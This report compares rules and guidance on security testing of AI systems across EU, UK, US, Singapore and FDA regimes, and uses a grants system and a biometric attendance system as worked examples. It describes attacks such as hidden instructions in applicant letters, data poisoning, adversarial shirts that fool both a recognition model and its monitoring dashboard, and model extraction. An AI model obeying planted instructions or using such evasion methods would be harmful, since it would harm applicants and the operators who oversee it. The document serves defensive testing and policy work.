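The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice uses "will" to state what signatories promise to do. Companies behind the most capable models can show that they meet Article 55 of the AI Act by following the code's safety and security chapter or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta declined. Meta must still comply with Article 55 if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU.

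The chapter deals with attacks in two places. Under model evaluation, it lists red teaming and other adversarial testing among the methods that signatories can use to assess systemic risks, alongside benchmarks and simulations. Under security, signatories set a goal that names the attackers they intend to withstand, including at least outsiders who do not work for a state and the company's own insiders. They then check their protection with measures such as:

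- frequent red teaming to find gaps in network and physical access
- rewards for outsiders who report flaws in public-facing services, where appropriate
- external security reviews, if the company lacks the expertise itself

A signatory may replace one of the listed security measures with another that achieves the same objective. The red teaming on this list is much closer to a penetration test than to the red teaming in the chapter's part on evaluation, which tests what the model can do for a malicious user. If a company reported only that it had "completed red teaming under the code", its customers would not know which kind it meant.

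The security measures are mainly meant to prevent theft of the model, so the grants company would still have to test for hostile letters itself, even if its supplier met every commitment in the code.

The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) sets out plans but creates no new duty to test. The Commission intends to expand Europe's capacity to evaluate models before they reach the market. It will also set up a secure platform where organisations in critical sectors can try out AI systems. Public administration is one of those sectors, so a government that buys a grants system might eventually be able to test it there.

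### The United States and Singapore

For American companies that develop AI for private customers, official guidance on testing is mostly voluntary. An executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-teaming results to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. CISA, which remains a co-publisher of the 2023 guidelines, also issued *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with the National Security Agency and allied agencies in April 2024. That document advises organisations to have outside experts penetration-test AI systems that are ready for deployment, and to run a full evaluation, including security tests, before they switch to a new version of a model. It is more specific than the ETSI standard on both points, but it is not binding.

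US federal agencies have a firmer rule. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, lists penetration testing as a separate control, and that control is in the minimum set for systems whose failure would do severe harm. Agencies must apply these minimum sets to their own systems, whether or not the systems contain AI. If an agency put the grants system in that category, it would have to arrange penetration tests at a frequency it chose. The control's wording would not require the testers to attack the scoring model.

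To address that gap, NIST announced a series of overlays in August 2025. These documents select and adapt controls from the catalogue for a particular kind of system. The planned series covers generative models, predictive models like the scoring model, and AI agents working alone or together. Overlays have a practical advantage over a new standard because agencies and their suppliers already organise their staff, contracts and audits around the catalogue.

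Singapore also relies on voluntary guidance. In October 2024 its Cyber Security Agency, one of the partners behind the 2023 guidelines, published guidelines on securing AI systems and a companion guide of practical measures. In October 2025 it opened a consultation on an addendum about AI agents. The testing pages of ETSI's guide repeatedly cite the companion guide, particularly its section on releasing AI systems responsibly, its annex on technical testing and its list of testing tools. European developers who follow ETSI's examples are therefore using some of Singapore's advice.

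Singapore also offers AI Verify, an open-source toolkit of standardised tests. According to the NCSC guidelines, it checks AI systems' performance against internationally recognised principles. A good result on these tests would not by itself be evidence that a system resists attack.

### A sector rule that asks for the report

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to demanding proof of a penetration test. Since 2023, federal law has required makers of medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to show, when they apply for approval, that they have processes to keep the devices reasonably secure. The law doesn't name any test, but the FDA's guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices, issued in 2023 and revised since, recommends that applications include penetration test reports.

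The FDA guidance says penetration test reports should describe the test's scope, duration, methods and results, and the testers' independence and expertise. It also recommends other evidence, including vulnerability scans, code analysis and tests with malformed inputs. The FDA recommends further testing at regular intervals after approval, for example once a year.

This is formally advice, and a manufacturer may offer other evidence. But in practice it carries more weight than most of the "shall" statements above, because the manufacturer can't sell the device until an FDA reviewer is satisfied, and the reviewer can ask for whatever is missing. No outside reviewer has to approve the grants system before it launches.

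The FDA wrote its advice with connected devices in mind, and a test report could contain all the recommended details even if the testers never attacked an AI model. For example, testers of a device that uses AI to find tumours in scans might test only its network connection and never try to alter an image. A separate FDA draft from January 2025, on devices that use AI, does list data poisoning and evasion among the threats manufacturers should consider.

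### The documents side by side

| Document | Legal force | Tests named | When | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC and CISA guidelines (2023) | Advice | Benchmarking and red teaming, as examples | Before release; major updates count as new versions | Provider |
| UK government code (2025) | Voluntary code | None | Before release and deployment ("shall"); after major updates ("should") | Developer and System Operator |
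| ETSI standard EN 304 223 (2025) | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | None | As in the UK code | Developer and System Operator |
| ETSI guide TR 104 128 (2025) | Advice | Penetration testing, red teaming, adversarial testing | Periodically, before release and after major updates | Developer and System Operator |
| AESIA guide (2025) | Advice | Penetration testing, red teaming, simulated adversarial attacks | Periodically and after updates | Mainly the provider |
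| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) | Voluntary code that supports compliance with Article 55 | Red teaming and other adversarial testing | Before release and during the model's life | Model provider, with outside help |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Binding on US federal agencies | Penetration testing, for high-impact systems | At a frequency the agency sets | Agency or its testers |
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) | Advice | Penetration testing | Before deployment; full evaluation of new model versions | Outside experts |
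| Singapore's guidelines and companion guide (2024) | Advice | Technical testing and validation | Before release | System owner |
| FDA guidance on medical devices | Advice on meeting a binding law | Penetration testing | Before approval, then regularly | Manufacturer or its testers |

The documents agree on more than the table suggests. Those written specifically for AI say that developers should test security before release, and most also say they should test again after a substantial change. They generally expect developers to identify the likely threats first. They also tend not to specify a passing result. The testing clauses from the UK, ETSI and the NCSC set no maximum attack success rate and no minimum number of days, so a developer could satisfy them even if the system failed its test badly. Separate clauses on managing risk cover how to respond to a failure.

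### Should rules name the tests?

One argument for naming specific tests is that it would help buyers compare bids. Suppose two companies offer the regional government a grants system, and both truthfully claim to conform to the ETSI standard. One spent an afternoon on a vulnerability scan, and the other paid a red team for three weeks. The second bid will cost more, but the buyer can't tell why from the claim of conformity. If the standard required a penetration test and an adversarial test, the first company would have to do more work or give up the claim. An authority could also prove much more easily that a test was missing than that a "security assessment process" was inadequate.

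Naming a test guarantees less than it seems to, however. A penetration test can be a two-day attempt on one login page, and adversarial testing can mean a few hundred old prompts from the internet. A company that wants only the certificate will buy the cheapest thing with the right name. ETSI's guide shows some awareness of the problem, since its reading list includes a paper called *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*

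Lists of named attacks and tests also go out of date, and they don't suit every system. The attacks listed in Article 15 of the AI Act already fit AI agents badly. A small group that releases a language model as a free download may have no online service for testers to break into, though it still needs to protect the download site. ETSI's guide lets such a group combine its own light red teaming with help from volunteers. A rule that required a professional red team could stop the group from publishing its model, without making large companies any more careful.

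Keeping the names in a separate guide deals with some of these problems, because a standards body can revise a technical report without changing the requirements. But it also lets developers meet the requirements without reading the guide.

A better rule would specify the evidence and leave the test names to the guide. The FDA's list of what belongs in a report is a good start. For an AI system, the report should also state the version tested, the access and number of tries that the testers had, and how often each attack worked. The ETSI standard already requires a threat analysis and a test, so it would need only one more "shall" requiring developers to test against each serious threat in their analysis or record why they had not. The company that ran only a scan could then no longer claim to conform unless it recorded why it had not tested against hostile letters.

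Rules that name penetration testing are still useful, as in NIST's catalogue for high-impact federal systems. Testers have practised it for decades, and agencies broadly know what they are buying. A rule that names adversarial testing should also specify which attacks it covers, because the term is much less settled.

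## Safeguards in the design phase and the tests that check them

Security by design means deciding how a system will resist attack before its purpose, data, structure and permissions become hard to change. The second principle of ETSI's baseline standard covers this. Its first requirement is that an organisation deciding whether to create an AI system "shall" document the problem it wants to solve, the security risks and the ways of reducing them.

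The best safeguard may be to use less AI. ETSI warns in its guide to the standard that an unnecessary AI system adds complexity and gives attackers more to attack. It suggests that an organisation that only needs simple summaries consider a task-specific algorithm instead of a large language model. If case handlers in the grants system need only the date and amount on each certificate, a small program could extract them. The system would then have no language model for hidden instructions to manipulate, which would protect it better than testing could.

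### The parts of a secure design

Most other safeguards depend on a threat model, a written account of what needs protection, who might attack it and how. ETSI's third principle requires a threat analysis and states that threat modelling "should" cover attacks such as poisoning, inversion and membership inference. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, also recommends a dedicated risk analysis when an organisation deploys AI.

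AESIA tells providers to begin by listing their assets (such as data, models and tools) and the people who work with them. Providers then identify each asset's weaknesses and record who is responsible for dealing with them. The list of people must include employees, because AESIA counts insiders with inappropriate roles among the "unauthorised third parties" in Article 15 of the AI Act.

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access that their work requires. ETSI applies this to the AI system itself, whose permissions on other systems must not go beyond what it needs to function. The language model in the grants system has to read one applicant's attachments, but it has no reason to search other applicants' files or change payment records. AESIA also separates staff permissions for adding, editing, deleting and using training data, and someone who is allowed to train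 the model need not be able to release it. These limits reduce the damage when an attack on the model succeeds.

Controlling data sources matters because people usually discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. ETSI therefore requires developers to document where public training data came from and how they obtained it. AESIA recommends version control, which shows who changed each record, and statistical checks for unexpected shifts in the data. It also lists a technique that rejects a new record if training on it lowers the model's performance. Poisoning aimed at a single kind of decision may barely affect overall performance, so AESIA includes a variant that measures performance only on the kind of decision under threat.

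The advice on choosing a model conflicts somewhat. AESIA discourages very widely known models because attackers can use a copy to prepare their attacks. But an obscure model has usually had less scrutiny, so its weaknesses may be unknown. AESIA partly acknowledges this by also recommending models whose exposure to attack is known and for which controls exist. ETSI adds that developers must manage the risk from model functions that the system doesn't use, such as image processing in a system that handles only text.

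Adversarial training, the usual way to train against known attacks, prepares a model for attacks similar to those in its training data but not necessarily for new ones. Input checks can stop some attacks before they reach the model. AESIA suggests looking for values outside the expected range, results with unusually low confidence, and series of nearly identical inputs, which may come from someone probing the system.

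Logging helps the operator notice and investigate an attack, though it doesn't prevent one. ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions, and developers to keep an audit trail that covers models, datasets and prompts. It only recommends that operators analyse their logs, although logs help to detect an attack in progress only if someone reads them.

### How design and testing depend on each other

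Testers use the threat model to decide what to attack. ETSI also intends its guide to inform test scenarios and test plans. The table shows how four entries in a threat model for the grants system could lead to tests and then to changes in the design.

| Threat | Safeguard | Test | Possible change if the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant alters a document to gain approval. | Adversarial training, input checks | Testers alter documents and count the wrong approvals. | The model no longer receives that kind of document. |
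| A letter contains hidden instructions. | Access to one applicant's file only | Testers submit hostile letters and see whether the language model can reach other files. | The language model's account loses permissions. |
| An employee tampers with training data. | Separate permissions, version control | Testers try to change a record from an ordinary staff account. | Every change needs a second person's approval. |
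| An outsider copies the model through the online eligibility checker. | Query limits, logging | Testers send large numbers of queries and see whether anyone notices. | The checker gives less detailed answers. |

The following invented figures illustrate the first row. The provider decides in advance to accept wrong approvals for at most 2% of altered documents. Testers alter 500 documents, and 60 of them (12%) lead to wrong approvals. Most of the 60 are rental contracts, which the scoring model reads as images.

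The provider could add the altered contracts to the training data and hope that the model learns to resist them. Or it could change the design so that applicants type in their rent, the system checks the figure against a public register of rental deposits, and the model never receives the contract. The second option costs more, but it prevents attacks through any altered contract, including those the testers did not think of.

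The testers then repeat the original 500 attacks and try 500 new ones that account for the change. Suppose only three of the new ones succeed, a rate of 0.6%. The safeguard has met the target, but the system now depends on a register it did not use before. The threat model needs a new entry for false or missing register data, and the next test has a wider scope.

A safeguard may also rely on a person. If the provider expects case handlers to catch false approvals, ETSI requires the provider or the operator to verify the technical measures that support the case handlers' review. Testers could do this by mixing altered applications with ordinary ones and counting how many the case handlers catch with the information on their screens.

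ETSI recommends testing major updates as new versions, so each one restarts the process. The change to the rental contracts would clearly count as a major update, since it alters both the model's inputs and the system's connections.

The AI Act uses a different concept, "substantial modification". According to AESIA's (2025) guide of practical examples, a change counts as one if the provider did not foresee it in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. A provider that planned yearly retraining from the start might therefore retrain without making a substantial modification, though it would still have good reason to test the new model.

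### The attendance system

AESIA's two running examples show how providers might apply these ideas from initial design to daily use. In the attendance system, cameras or other biometric sensors recognise employees as they enter and leave work and record their hours, without the employees having to do anything.

The provider assigns responsibility for security at the start and includes its data protection officer in the design team. It then carries out a risk analysis and finds two ways to falsify attendance. Someone with access to the training data could swap labels so that the system associates their own face with a colleague's name. An employee could also wear a T-shirt with a pattern designed to disrupt recognition, and the model might then record the wrong person or fail to find the wearer in its database.

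To counter label swapping, the provider can look for images whose labels differ from those of similar images. It combines two techniques from research to counter the shirt. The first uses the model's confidence and a search for similar examples to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. The second hides the few features that most influenced a decision and checks whether the answer changes, which is more likely for manipulated inputs than for natural ones.

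Once the system is built, the provider relies on code scans and periodic AI-oriented penetration tests. The scans might reveal a route to the training labels, but they cannot show whether the patterned shirt fools the model. Only the adversarial attacks in the penetration tests could test this, and only if the testers print some patterns and wear them past the cameras, because a pattern that fools the model in a digital image may fail on folded cloth in poor light.

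A good test could also expose a weakness in the example's monitoring. Staff use a dashboard that shows unusual behaviour by department and area, but it relies on the same two techniques that protect the model. A shirt that defeats both would probably not trigger an alarm. Testers should therefore record whether the dashboard flagged each successful attack. If it did not, the provider could compare attendance records with an independent source, such as computer log-ins.

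### The grants system

In AESIA's version of the grants system, the model's output directly determines who receives aid and sets a range for the amount. The model's resistance to attack therefore matters more than it would if a case handler made the decision.

The provider, a start-up, begins with a simple spreadsheet that shows which employees can use which assets. It trains the model on ten years of past decisions from the central government. The data are anonymised, but the provider still considers membership inference a risk. It therefore uses differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to make individual records harder to identify. Because applicants supply the inputs, it also installs a check for values outside the expected domain. It uses adversarial training and "feature denoising" to counter applicants who try to obtain a grant with a malicious pattern of data. Feature denoising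 tries to remove the disturbance that an attack causes inside the model.

The red team's automated tests, which run after every change to the model, are especially useful because the safeguards can affect one another. For example, noise that protects privacy may make the model less accurate. Testing each safeguard alone would not show how they perform together.

The red team should pay particular attention to two safeguards, the domain check and feature denoising. The domain check would catch a monthly rent of €50,000, but not a false rent of €950 from someone who pays €700. A sensible attacker would choose plausible values, so the red team should too. AESIA's glossary explains feature denoising in terms of disturbances to images, while the inputs in this example are tables of numbers and categories. It may also work on tables, but the provider would need to attack the model with and without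 it to find out.

The tests also have to apply where the system will run. Regional and local governments install it on their own premises, where hardware settings or library versions may differ from the provider's. The provider therefore packages the system in containers with the software it needs, which makes the test results more likely to hold at those sites. But each government's user accounts and network are outside the containers, so the operator's own test before deployment should concentrate on those.

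### A published defence that stopped working

AESIA recommends defensive distillation as one way to make a model resistant to evasion. A developer trains one model in the usual way and then trains a second on the first model's probabilities. For an application that the first model learned to label "eligible", the second might learn "95% eligible". AESIA's glossary describes the second model as "mucho más robusto" (much more robust).

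In early tests, defensive distillation reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, two of the technique's inventors, Papernot and McDaniel, reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also worked against another known attack.

The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reached the opposite conclusion in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They made a distilled model misread 96.4% of images of handwritten digits as a digit of their choice. In August, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reported stronger attacks with a success rate of 100% on image models both with and without distillation. The defence had stopped the older attacks from finding adversarial examples without removing those examples.

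The early figures were accurate, but they measured the weakness of the attacks as well as the strength of the model. A test can establish only a minimum for the share of inputs on which the best possible attack would succeed. A measured success rate of 0.5% therefore shows only that this share is at least 0.5%, and for distillation the actual share turned out to be 100%. Only a formal proof could set an upper limit.

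Carlini and Wagner advised designers to test any new defence against at least their attacks before trusting it, and to show that attacks developed on an unprotected model do not also work on the protected one. Their attacks became a common benchmark, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) notes that one of them also got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Researchers now try to evaluate a defence with adaptive attacks, which they design with knowledge of that defence. A provider that wants a serious test should therefore tell its testers which safeguards it has built.

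These experiments do not prove that distillation would fail in every system. Carlini and Wagner worked with images and assumed an attacker with full access to the model, whereas most grant applicants have no access and get few tries. But Carlini and Wagner considered full access a realistic assumption, since attackers can train a substitute model. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes a study in which distillation also made little or no difference to the robustness of a text-processing model. The tutorial covers a revised version of distillation by its inventors, but a provider would need to test that as carefully as any new defence.

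AESIA's guide appeared in December 2025, nine years after Carlini and Wagner's results, but its reference list includes only the original proposal for distillation and neither of their papers. However, the same entry recommends testing the model with collections of known attacks, and a provider that did so with strong enough attacks would probably discover the problem. If a provider only copied "defensive distillation" into its technical documentation, it would be listing a cybersecurity measure, as Annex IV of the AI Act requires, but that measure might give no protection.

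### Design and testing on a limited budget

The main argument for spending on design first is that late tests tend to lead to patches. Suppose testers find, two weeks before launch, that the language model's account can change payment records, and splitting the account properly would take six weeks. The company can delay the launch, accept the risk, or add a filter that blocks the particular letters the testers used. The filter is the cheapest option, but it leaves the underlying weakness in place. A threat model written months earlier could have prevented the problem at almost no cost.

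The opposite argument is that nobody knows how well a design protects a system until someone attacks it. A company that spent six months building its security around defensive distillation would have wasted most of the money it spent, even if its engineers had followed the guidance carefully. Distillation's inventors said one advantage was that defenders did not have to generate adversarial examples. That saves work, but it also makes it easier to finish the design without attacking the model.

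Both arguments are sound, and they conflict only because specialists' time is limited. ETSI lets operators consider the cost of implementation when they choose controls, in line with their tolerance for risk, and accepts that some additional risk will remain in AI systems. In its guide to risk management, AESIA (2025) likewise allows measures in proportion to the risk, its impact on the organisation and the cost, but asks for special attention to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider that considers only its own budget would overlook the harm to an applicant who wrongly loses income support.

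Choosing when to test is also difficult. The system will change after an early test, so a good result soon goes out of date. Testing the nearly finished system gives more lasting results but leaves little time for repairs. Bad results from early tests stay useful for longer, because if a safeguard fails against a simple attack on a prototype, the company has good reason to replace it before building on it.

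A company with 12 weeks of a specialist's time might therefore spend two on the threat model and permissions, one on attacking a prototype, five on building the safeguards that withstood the attack, two on testing the whole system, and two on repairs and a retest. The exact split matters less than attacking the prototype early and reserving time at the end for testing and repairs.

If the company has a smaller budget, it should start with permissions. Someone can check in an afternoon whether the language model's account can open another applicant's file, and a properly enforced limit works no matter how an attacker manipulates the model. Defences inside the model cost more to test and are more likely to fail against a new attack, so the company should not rely on them alone to protect anything important.

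## Who does the testing: the role of cybersecurity experts

Cybersecurity experts start work well before a test and continue after it. In the grants system, they would help to write the threat model, because the engineers who built the scoring model may know little about how fraudsters behave. They would then design the attacks, carry them out and judge how serious each finding is. These judgements matter because the company can't fix everything at once. An attack that any applicant can carry out may be more urgent than one that works more often but needs an administrator's password. After the repairs, someone has to check whether the weakness is gone or has only moved to another part of the system. Later, an auditor may examine whether the company did this work properly.

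Experts also help write the rules. AESIA's cybersecurity guide, for example, drew on technical advisers and a group of experts as well as companies and public authorities. This work requires people who understand attacks, though some of them also sell tests and so gain from rules that require testing.

### Who the testers are

| Who | Position | What they can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
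| The developer's security staff | Employees who protect the system | Test at any time with full access | They check their own work. |
| Internal red team | Employees who attack the system but do not build it | Repeat attacks after every change | They have the same employer as the builders. |
| Hired tester | An outside firm under contract | Attack the system for a few days or weeks | The client pays and approves the scope. |
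| Outside auditor | A firm that checks claims and practices against a standard | Compare test reports with what the company actually does | The auditor may depend on what the company chooses to show. |
| Notified body | An assessor designated under EU law | Demand more tests and refuse a certificate | The law involves it for only some systems. |
| Government institute | A public body with its own researchers | Test models using knowledge of national security threats | It has time for only a few models. |
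| Volunteer | An outsider with no contract | Report a flaw in a service open to the public | The volunteer has little access and may face legal trouble. |

The grants system would not need a notified body, but some biometric systems would. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the provider of a biometric system can assess its own compliance only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. A notified body must be independent of the provider, and its assessors must not have helped design the system or sold advice that compromises their judgment. If the notified body isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters. This puts it in a much stronger position than a hired tester, whose report the client can ignore. The Act requires notified bodies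 to have staff who understand AI, but not specifically penetration testers.

Government institutes concentrate on the most capable models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that state-backed evaluators have "unique capability and expertise" for assessing risks to national security. According to Brundage and colleagues, AISI and its American counterpart found safety problems that developers then dealt with before release. Such an institute might test the language model inside the grants system, but probably not the grants system itself.

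### What "independent" means

ETSI's baseline standard has one provision on who should test, which recommends that developers and system operators use "independent security testers with technical skills relevant to their AI systems". A company can claim conformity without following this recommendation. The standard also doesn't define "independent", so a company could apply the word to its own red team or to a consultancy that designed the defences it is now testing.

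Brundage and colleagues use "independent" more strictly and don't count a company's internal audit department, even if it is separate from the product teams. But an outside firm can be under more pressure than a well-protected employee, so it also helps to ask who pays the testers, whom they report to, who chooses the scope and who controls publication.

Most hired testers are paid by the company they test. A fee that depends on a good result creates an obvious conflict of interest. A fixed fee is better, but the testers may still hope for another contract next year. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors avoid depending heavily on one client. In financial auditing, the warning level is often 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that this threshold would suit a field with so few leading AI companies. They also want a strict separation between auditing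 and consulting. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm could end up auditing work it had helped to design. A security consultancy that recommended the grants system's input checks would have the same problem if it later tested them.

Who testers report to matters most when they are employees. An internal red team that reports to the head of product has to report problems to the person who most wants to launch. Brundage and colleagues describe how Boeing employees represented the US aviation regulator in certifying the company's own aircraft. In internal surveys, 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. A red team would be better placed to raise problems if it reported to someone with no responsibility for the launch date.

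Brundage and colleagues think auditors should choose their own methods and be free to widen their inquiry when they find something unexpected. A penetration tester can't have quite that freedom, since attacking a system without permission may be a crime. A reasonable compromise is for the testers to propose the scope and for the report to list everything the client excluded and why. The regional government could then see, for example, that nobody had tested the language model because its supplier refused.

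Publication is harder to settle because a company that controls the report can hide a bad result, but publishing every detail before the repairs are finished would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Contracts for assessing the leading AI models are usually confidential, and some companies don't name their assessors. A buyer like the regional government can more simply require the full test report in the purchase contract.

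### Which skills count

Someone can be an excellent penetration tester without being able to do a machine-learning researcher's job, and vice versa, because the two jobs require different skills. Penetration testers usually learn about networks, software flaws and logins, and how to combine small weaknesses to break into a system. Machine-learning researchers learn statistics, how models train and how to search for inputs that cause models to make errors.

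In the grants system, a machine-learning researcher might find a tiny change to a scanned contract that always fools the scoring model, without noticing that the upload page compresses every image and so removes the change. A penetration tester would probably check how the upload page works, but might not be able to tell whether one strange decision by the model was an ordinary error. Neither would necessarily know which false documents are easy for people committing benefit fraud to obtain, so the provider also needs someone who has investigated fraud.

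The specialists also need to read each other's reports, or they may miss how serious a combination of weaknesses is. Brundage and colleagues address this by giving one lead auditor responsibility for the whole audit and access to the findings of any separate security assessment.

Buyers may also find it hard to judge testers' competence. Conventional penetration testers can show long-established professional certificates. For auditors of the leading AI companies, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic level covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialist endorsements in areas such as information security. They would let people without accreditation work on parts of an audit, partly to train newcomers. They also see university researchers as a large source of potential auditors. A certificate would only show that someone had the right training.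 For the grants system, a buyer would learn more by asking what similar systems the testers had attacked and what they had found.

Staff who don't run tests also need some of this knowledge. ETSI's standard requires organisations to include AI security in their training, adapt it to each person's role and teach developers secure coding for AI. AESIA lists poisoning, adversarial attacks and access control among the topics to cover, and recommends training the deployer's staff, with more depth for those who configure or administer the system. This training helps a case handler recognise a suspicious document or an engineer understand a test report, but it doesn't teach either of them to attack systems at an expert level.

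### The Spanish approach

AESIA emphasizes clear responsibility more than independence. It has the provider assign responsibility for security at the start, and it recommends recording, for each threat, who does the work, who answers for it, and whom to consult or inform. This prevents the common problem of everyone assuming that a colleague has dealt with a finding.

The data protection officer, who oversees how an organisation handles personal data, attends whenever the planning group makes security decisions. The officer may not know how to attack systems but can still improve a test. For instance, testers who attempt inversion on the grants system might recover facts about real applicants, so the officer could insist on invented records or on rules for deleting the results.

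In AESIA's attendance example, the company compares its staff's skills with the work required, considers hiring more people, and concludes that its existing staff in risk management, development and installation can do all of it. It then trains them, partly with AESIA's guide, and updates the training programme every six months. The company does the quarterly reviews itself, and only the yearly audit is external.

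This plan is realistic for a small company, but the company judges its own competence, and a team with no experienced attacker may not know what it is missing. The example doesn't specify who carries out the AI-oriented penetration tests. If the company's developers do, the yearly audit may be the only time an outsider examines the system, and an auditor who mainly reads records could miss the same flaws as the developers. AESIA recommends elsewhere that audits include simulated attacks, and the company would do well to require them in the auditor's contract.

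### In-house or outside testing

The main argument for in-house testing is the testers' knowledge of the system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and how they developed them. It says outside assessors bring independent methods and specialised expertise, but can only complement internal safety work. In-house testers can also start at once, repeat a test after every change and keep the model on the company's own servers.

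An industry body has an interest in keeping control with its members, but Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny, agree that outside penetration tests should not replace in-house security work. The two sides disagree mostly about how much anyone else should trust the in-house results. A customer who can't inspect the system has little reason to trust the seller's claims about it. Outsiders also notice things that insiders have stopped seeing, and penetration tests can reveal serious flaws that even highly qualified internal teams have missed.

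However, outside testing is limited by the testers' access. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators of the leading AI models get the same access as an ordinary user and seldom have more than a few weeks, while some have only days. Evaluators also have much less computing power than the developer, and a company may update its model halfway through the work, which makes the earlier results invalid. Under these conditions, an independent test may reveal less than an internal one. If the grants company gave an outside firm three days with the public web form, the firm could truthfully report finding nothing serious, but the regional government would learn very little.

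Companies have reasons to limit outside testers' access, since each additional person who can copy the model gives thieves another way to steal it, and test data may include personal information. To reduce these risks, testers can work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops. A more technical solution is a secure computing environment that stops the testers from copying the model and the company from watching the tests. Anthropic and AISI have tried one such system, PySyft, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

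Testers also need protection, because a company that keeps their hostile inputs could train its model to pass the next test without making it much safer. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the testers' consent.

Cost and a shortage of qualified people also limit outside testing. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that even a basic audit of a leading AI company would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a more thorough one $1 million or more. A test of the grants system should cost far less because the system is much smaller. The shortage also affects independence, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that make them and still own shares. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with direct shares in the audited company from leading an audit, but would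 let them help if they disclose their holdings.

A small provider could have its own staff run the frequent, repetitive tests and spend its outside budget on one serious test before launch. It should give the outside testers the model file, the threat model and the results of earlier tests. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, but the testers won't spend as much time rediscovering what the provider already knows.

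### What auditing can borrow from penetration testing

Brundage and colleagues treat penetration testing as one of several models for auditing AI companies. They borrow its idea that skilled people should look for unexpected failures and combine them, rather than work through a checklist. Testers can think like attackers and still cooperate with the company, repeating their attacks as it fixes flaws. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws can add continuous scrutiny between formal tests. Although a company needs some privacy while it fixes a problem, the findings should eventually become public so that others can learn from them.

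These are sensible lessons about method, but penetration testing is a poor model of independence. The client normally chooses and pays the testers, approves the scope and owns the report. Brundage and colleagues criticise these same arrangements in financial auditing. For independence, they draw on finance and aviation instead. They want a public body that could inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation, as a similar body already does for firms that audit American public companies.

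Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, and so might benefit from the demand its proposals would create. The paper discloses their affiliations, and its criticism of client-paid audits would disadvantage some of those organisations. Still, its estimates of what audits would achieve come from people who believe in them, and the audits it describes are too new for anyone to have measured their effect.

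### Outside evaluators under the EU code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further than ETSI in requiring outside evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model has already been shown to be comparably safe or the company can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict rules on security and confidentiality. They get adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations and the version with the fewest safety restrictions.

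The second exception could become a loophole, since a company could search half-heartedly and find nobody. Before the code was final, the think tank interface proposed requiring outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a four-week search had failed. The final text gives a similar example of a reasonable search, a public call open for 20 business days. The think tank also called for an accreditation scheme, partly to make model providers confident about sharing information with assessors.

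*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the code's chapter on safety and security, requires each company that signs to send a report on its model to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. If the company used outside evaluators, it must explain why it chose them and what access and resources they had, or have them tell the office directly. If it used none, it must justify that. The report must also include any available reports from the evaluators and from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The evaluators decide whether to publish their findings, although a restrictive contract could leave them with little to publish.

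These evaluators assess systemic risks, so an expert in biological weapons may be well qualified for the work without knowing how to break into a data centre. A company needs different people for the code's outside security reviews.

Under the same chapter, signatories divide responsibility for risk inside the company into overseeing it, managing it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the whole arrangement is adequate. In the code's model arrangement, the head of research or product could manage the risk, but the executive who monitors it must not also be responsible for research or products. That executive would be a good person for an internal red team to report to. The code also requires management to provide enough staff, money, information and computing power for these jobs. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys of whether employees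 feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against those who report risks to the authorities.

Companies evidently need help with these rules. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) identifies the division of responsibilities as the measure that most needs clarification and provides a detailed checklist for it.

### Stricter rules in finance

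EU financial law settles many points that ETSI leaves open. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, authorities select important financial firms that must undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. Specialists first study who is likely to attack the firm and how. Testers then imitate those attackers on the firm's live systems, and only a few people in the firm know about the test. The method comes largely from TIBER-EU, a framework that the EU's central banks published in 2018.

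DORA requires testers to have a very good reputation and proven expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red teaming. They must also be certified by an accreditation body or follow a formal code of conduct, and they must carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. Under more detailed rules from 2025, an outside team should normally have a manager with at least five years' experience and two other testers with at least two years each.

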